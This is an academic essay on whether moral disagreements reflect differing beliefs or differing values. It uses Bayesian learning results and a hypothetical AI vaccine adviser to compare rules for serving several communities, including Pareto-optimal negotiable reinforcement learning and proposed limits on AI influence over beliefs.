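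In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for an actual moral disagreement that would survive agreement on the facts. They discussed research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on attitudes to violence in the American South. In one study, employers received a letter from a job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight over his fiancée. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones. When the applicant instead admitted stealing cars, southern employers were no more sympathetic than northern ones. Doris and Plakias argued that ignorance, bias and irrationality do not easily explain such findings, and that some moral disagreement may therefore be fundamental.

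The letter gave every employer the same account of the killing, but they could still hold different beliefs about what happens to a man who lets an insult pass. Nisbett and Cohen trace the southern attitude to herding communities with little law enforcement, where a man who seemed weak could lose his animals to thieves. A southern employer might still believe that backing down invites worse treatment, or might value honour for its own sake. The letters support Doris and Plakias only if the second explanation is right, and we can't tell from the replies whether it is.

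Believers in convergence face the same problem when they cite disagreements that look factual or moral judgements that most societies share, because agreement or disagreement alone doesn't show whether people share values. At a cost of 2, for example, A and B disagree although they share values, while A and C agree although they don't (a mild case of spurious unanimity). The study in which Americans and Norwegians divided pay after a lottery is better evidence against convergence, because the experimenters had fixed the relevant fact.

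### Shared evidence without shared beliefs

"Sharing the facts" might mean believing the same things or only seeing the same evidence. Savage thought shared evidence would eventually lead to shared beliefs, because anyone who gives the truth a nonzero probability will eventually learn it from informative evidence.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that shared evidence may not bring people to agreement if they are even slightly unsure how to interpret it. Suppose two villages want to know whether their river causes a fever. The first puts the probability at one third and the second at two thirds. Every week a clinic reports either that the river causes the fever or that it doesn't. The first village expects the reports to be right 70% of the time and the second expects 80%, each give or take one percentage point.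 Each also allows a 1% chance that the reports are uninformative, in which case any proportion of them might blame the river, whether or not it causes the fever.

After many years, 70% of the reports have blamed the river. Each village applies Bayes' rule:

odds that the river is to blame = prior odds × f(70% if to blame) ÷ f(70% if not),

where f is the probability density that the village had given to that proportion. The first village expected 70% if the river was to blame and 30% if it was not. For this village, f is 0.01 + 0.99 ÷ 0.02, or about 49.5, in the first case and only 0.01 in the second. Its odds move from 2 to 1 against to about 2,500 to 1 in favour. The second village expected either 80% or 20%. It attributes 70% to uninformative reports and stays at two thirds.

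| Share of reports blaming the river | First village's final belief | Second village's final belief |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | Nearly 100% |
| 70% | Nearly 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 30% | Nearly 0% | 67% |
| 20% | 33% | Nearly 0% |

The gap never falls below a third. More reports would not close it, because both villages already know what proportion of reports blame the river. They agree on how likely next week's report is to blame the river, but still disagree about whether the river is at fault. Before the first report appeared, each village was about 99% sure that it would learn the truth and the other would not. The gap would remain even if the 1% doubt were reduced to one in a million.

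Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some vanishingly small doubt can break agreement in any model where people would otherwise agree, though not every doubt will. In their main example, agreement survives if the probability of surprising proportions falls off quickly, as in a bell curve, and fails if it falls off slowly. They also show that when the doubt is small, beliefs may stay close for a long time before separating, so communities with limited evidence might agree for as long as it matters.

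People will also come to agree if they are all certain how the evidence arises, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls holding a dogmatic belief, and the evidence can distinguish the possible answers. But such certainty isn't always sensible. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites and suspect a secret weapons programme. If the inspectors found residue everywhere in the country, they should start to doubt the test.

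A disagreement that remains after everyone has seen the evidence may not be about values. The two villages disagree, yet they may care equally about fever, and neither has reasoned badly.

### Replacing a community's beliefs

An AI system that advises the health ministry may have to act before anyone has answered these questions. Suppose the vaccine costs 2, the system estimates the probability of an outbreak at 0.5, and its only information about A, B and C is their ceilings (5, 1 and 5).

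It could treat the communities as Yudkowsky would treat Fred, replacing their beliefs with its own and acting on the values it has inferred. If it correctly infers that B values protection at 10, it will have B vaccinated, which is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 by B's own values.

The system may be wrong about the facts or about the communities' values. If the real chance is 0.1, it has made B pay 2 for protection worth 1. If it misreads values by assuming that all three communities believe the chance is 0.1, it infers that A values protection at 50. At its own estimate of 0.5, it would then let A pay up to 25 for protection that is really worth 5 to A. In both cases, the community whose beliefs the system overrules bears the loss.

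### Respecting choices, beliefs included

The system could instead let each community decide, and then it wouldn't need to separate beliefs from values. A and C would accept the vaccine, and B would refuse it. If the real chance is 0.5, B misses a gain of 3, and its children share the loss although they had no say.

Communities cannot each decide for themselves when they share one system that has to make a single choice. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, ask how such a system could be *Pareto optimal*, so that no other policy would be better for one party, by that party's own beliefs and values, without being worse for another. With two parties, it must choose the action that maximises

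w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂].

Here w is a party's starting weight, P is the probability its beliefs gave to what the system has observed so far, and E[U] is the utility the party now expects from the action. The system therefore uses each party's own beliefs to judge what serves that party, and increasingly favours the parties whose beliefs predicted the observations better.

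*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. An even split gives each of them 20. Giving the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green gives each an expected 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this bet. The paper proves that if the robot instead gives each owner's values a fixed weight, at least one owner expects less than 27, whatever the weights are.

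Desai and colleagues tested the rule with a simulated robot on a grid. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that one move in five would slip. The robot set off towards goal 2, but after eight moves without a slip it turned towards goal 1. Under the second party's beliefs, such a streak had a probability of only 0.8⁸, or 17%. In another trial the first move slipped, and the first party's influence immediately fell to zero.

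Suppose A, B and C share a system and start with equal influence over it. Two seasons with outbreaks follow, then one without. The probability of this sequence was 0.5³, or 0.125, under A's beliefs and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.009, under B's and C's. A's influence therefore grows about 14-fold relative to theirs. C loses as much influence as B, although C cares most about protection, and the shift affects all the system's later decisions, including those unrelated to disease. Three seasons without outbreaks would instead have increased B's and C's influence nearly sixfold relative to A's.

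The communities that predicted badly lose out, and so do their descendants, who never agreed to the bet. Critch and Russell note that the arrangement is useful only if the parties are still willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. In the grid test, the losing party's expectations fell sharply when the robot turned, and a real party might try to withdraw at that point.

One advantage of the rule is that a system can apply it without being able to tell beliefs from values. Imagine a second Alice, who thinks red and green equally likely but enjoys a red cake 1.8 times as much as the first Alice does and a green one only 0.2 times as much. Probability times utility is the same for both Alices, so the robot would treat them identically. (This follows from the formula, though Desai and colleagues do not draw the conclusion.) With the first Alice, the robot is settling a bet about the facts,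 while with the second it is giving her the cake when she would enjoy it most. People may approve of only one of these arrangements.

The result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch and Russell call this critical because people normally adjust their beliefs when they learn that others disagree. The two fever villages satisfy this assumption. For less stubborn disagreements, Critch and Russell suggest helping the parties share information first, perhaps in exchange for changes to their weights.

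### Acting only where every explanation agrees

A more cautious system could keep every pair of beliefs and values that fits a community's choices and act only when all of them favour acting. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a community that would pay up to 5 for protection must value it at 5 or more. Using the system's probability estimate of 0.5, the expected value of protection is at least 2.5 for both A and C. That is more than protection costs, so the system can vaccinate both without knowing what they believe.

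For B, the same reasoning guarantees only that protection is worth at least 0.5, so the system has to ask. Protection is worth its cost if b is above 4, which, given B's ceiling of 1, means B's p is below 0.25. The system could therefore ask B whether it thinks the chance of an outbreak is less than one in four, without needing B's exact values.

This question works only if the system has considered the right explanations. Community D, which has the same ceiling as B, would answer no because it thinks an outbreak is quite likely. The system would conclude that D cares little about protection, when D actually doubts that the vaccine works. Asking D how much it would pay for a vaccine that was certain to work would expose the mistake, but the system would ask this only if it had considered that D might doubt the vaccine.

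*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) discusses a strict rule of this type that Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed for people whose preferences change. The rule requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction under every possible reward function. Inaction passes this test, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often lead to inaction in practice. The vaccine system could act for A and C only because it relied on its estimate of 0.5. If it allowed for a real chance of 0.1, protection might be worth as little as 0.5 to either of them, and the system could not act for anyone. It would also have to decide what counts as inaction, since withholding a vaccine that A has asked for is different from leaving A to choose.

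The table compares the policies when the system relies on its estimate of 0.5 and reads B's values correctly.

| Policy | Who gets the vaccine | If the real chance is 0.5 | If the real chance is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace beliefs | A, B and C | Nobody loses | A and B lose 1 each |
| Let each community decide | A and C | B misses a gain of 3 | A loses 1 |
| Act where explanations agree, and ask | A and C at once, B after answering | B loses if an outbreak comes before it answers | A and B lose 1 each |

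A would have chosen the vaccine anyway, so its loss in the last column comes from its own belief. B's comes from the system's.

### A rule against making errors worse

The adviser could also tell B its estimate and let B choose again. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how AI systems influence people, and one of them, *epistemic integrity*, covers this case. An interaction must not be expected to increase the error in any belief that shapes someone's preferences. The system may also help reduce the error where the evidence is reliable. The rule applies to factual errors, not moral disagreement, and they advise caution where evidence is limited.

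Under this rule, an assistant could not please the second river village by persuading people that raw water was even safer than they thought. It could stay silent while they drank it, because silence would leave their error unchanged. The proposal is a sketch that its authors have not tested, and it doesn't specify how to measure error. Someone must also decide which disagreements are factual. In the fever example, each village would say the other was mistaken, and the rule alone doesn't settle whether Corrie's belief about its ancestors is an error that the system may help reduce.

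Another of Kanwal and Tran's limits, *bounded influence*, restricts how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences. When nobody can observe the preferences directly, they suggest comparing how people would act in a fixed situation. Suppose the adviser convinces B that the chance of an outbreak is 0.5, and B starts accepting the vaccine. An auditor who saw only B's choices, without measuring B's beliefs, might mistake the corrected error for a large shift in preferences and order the adviser to stop telling B the truth.

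Kanwal and Tran would have a system keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. For B, the ministry could store enough doses for everyone and wait. It would then pay for vaccine that B might never use, and the doses would protect nobody in B until B changed its mind.
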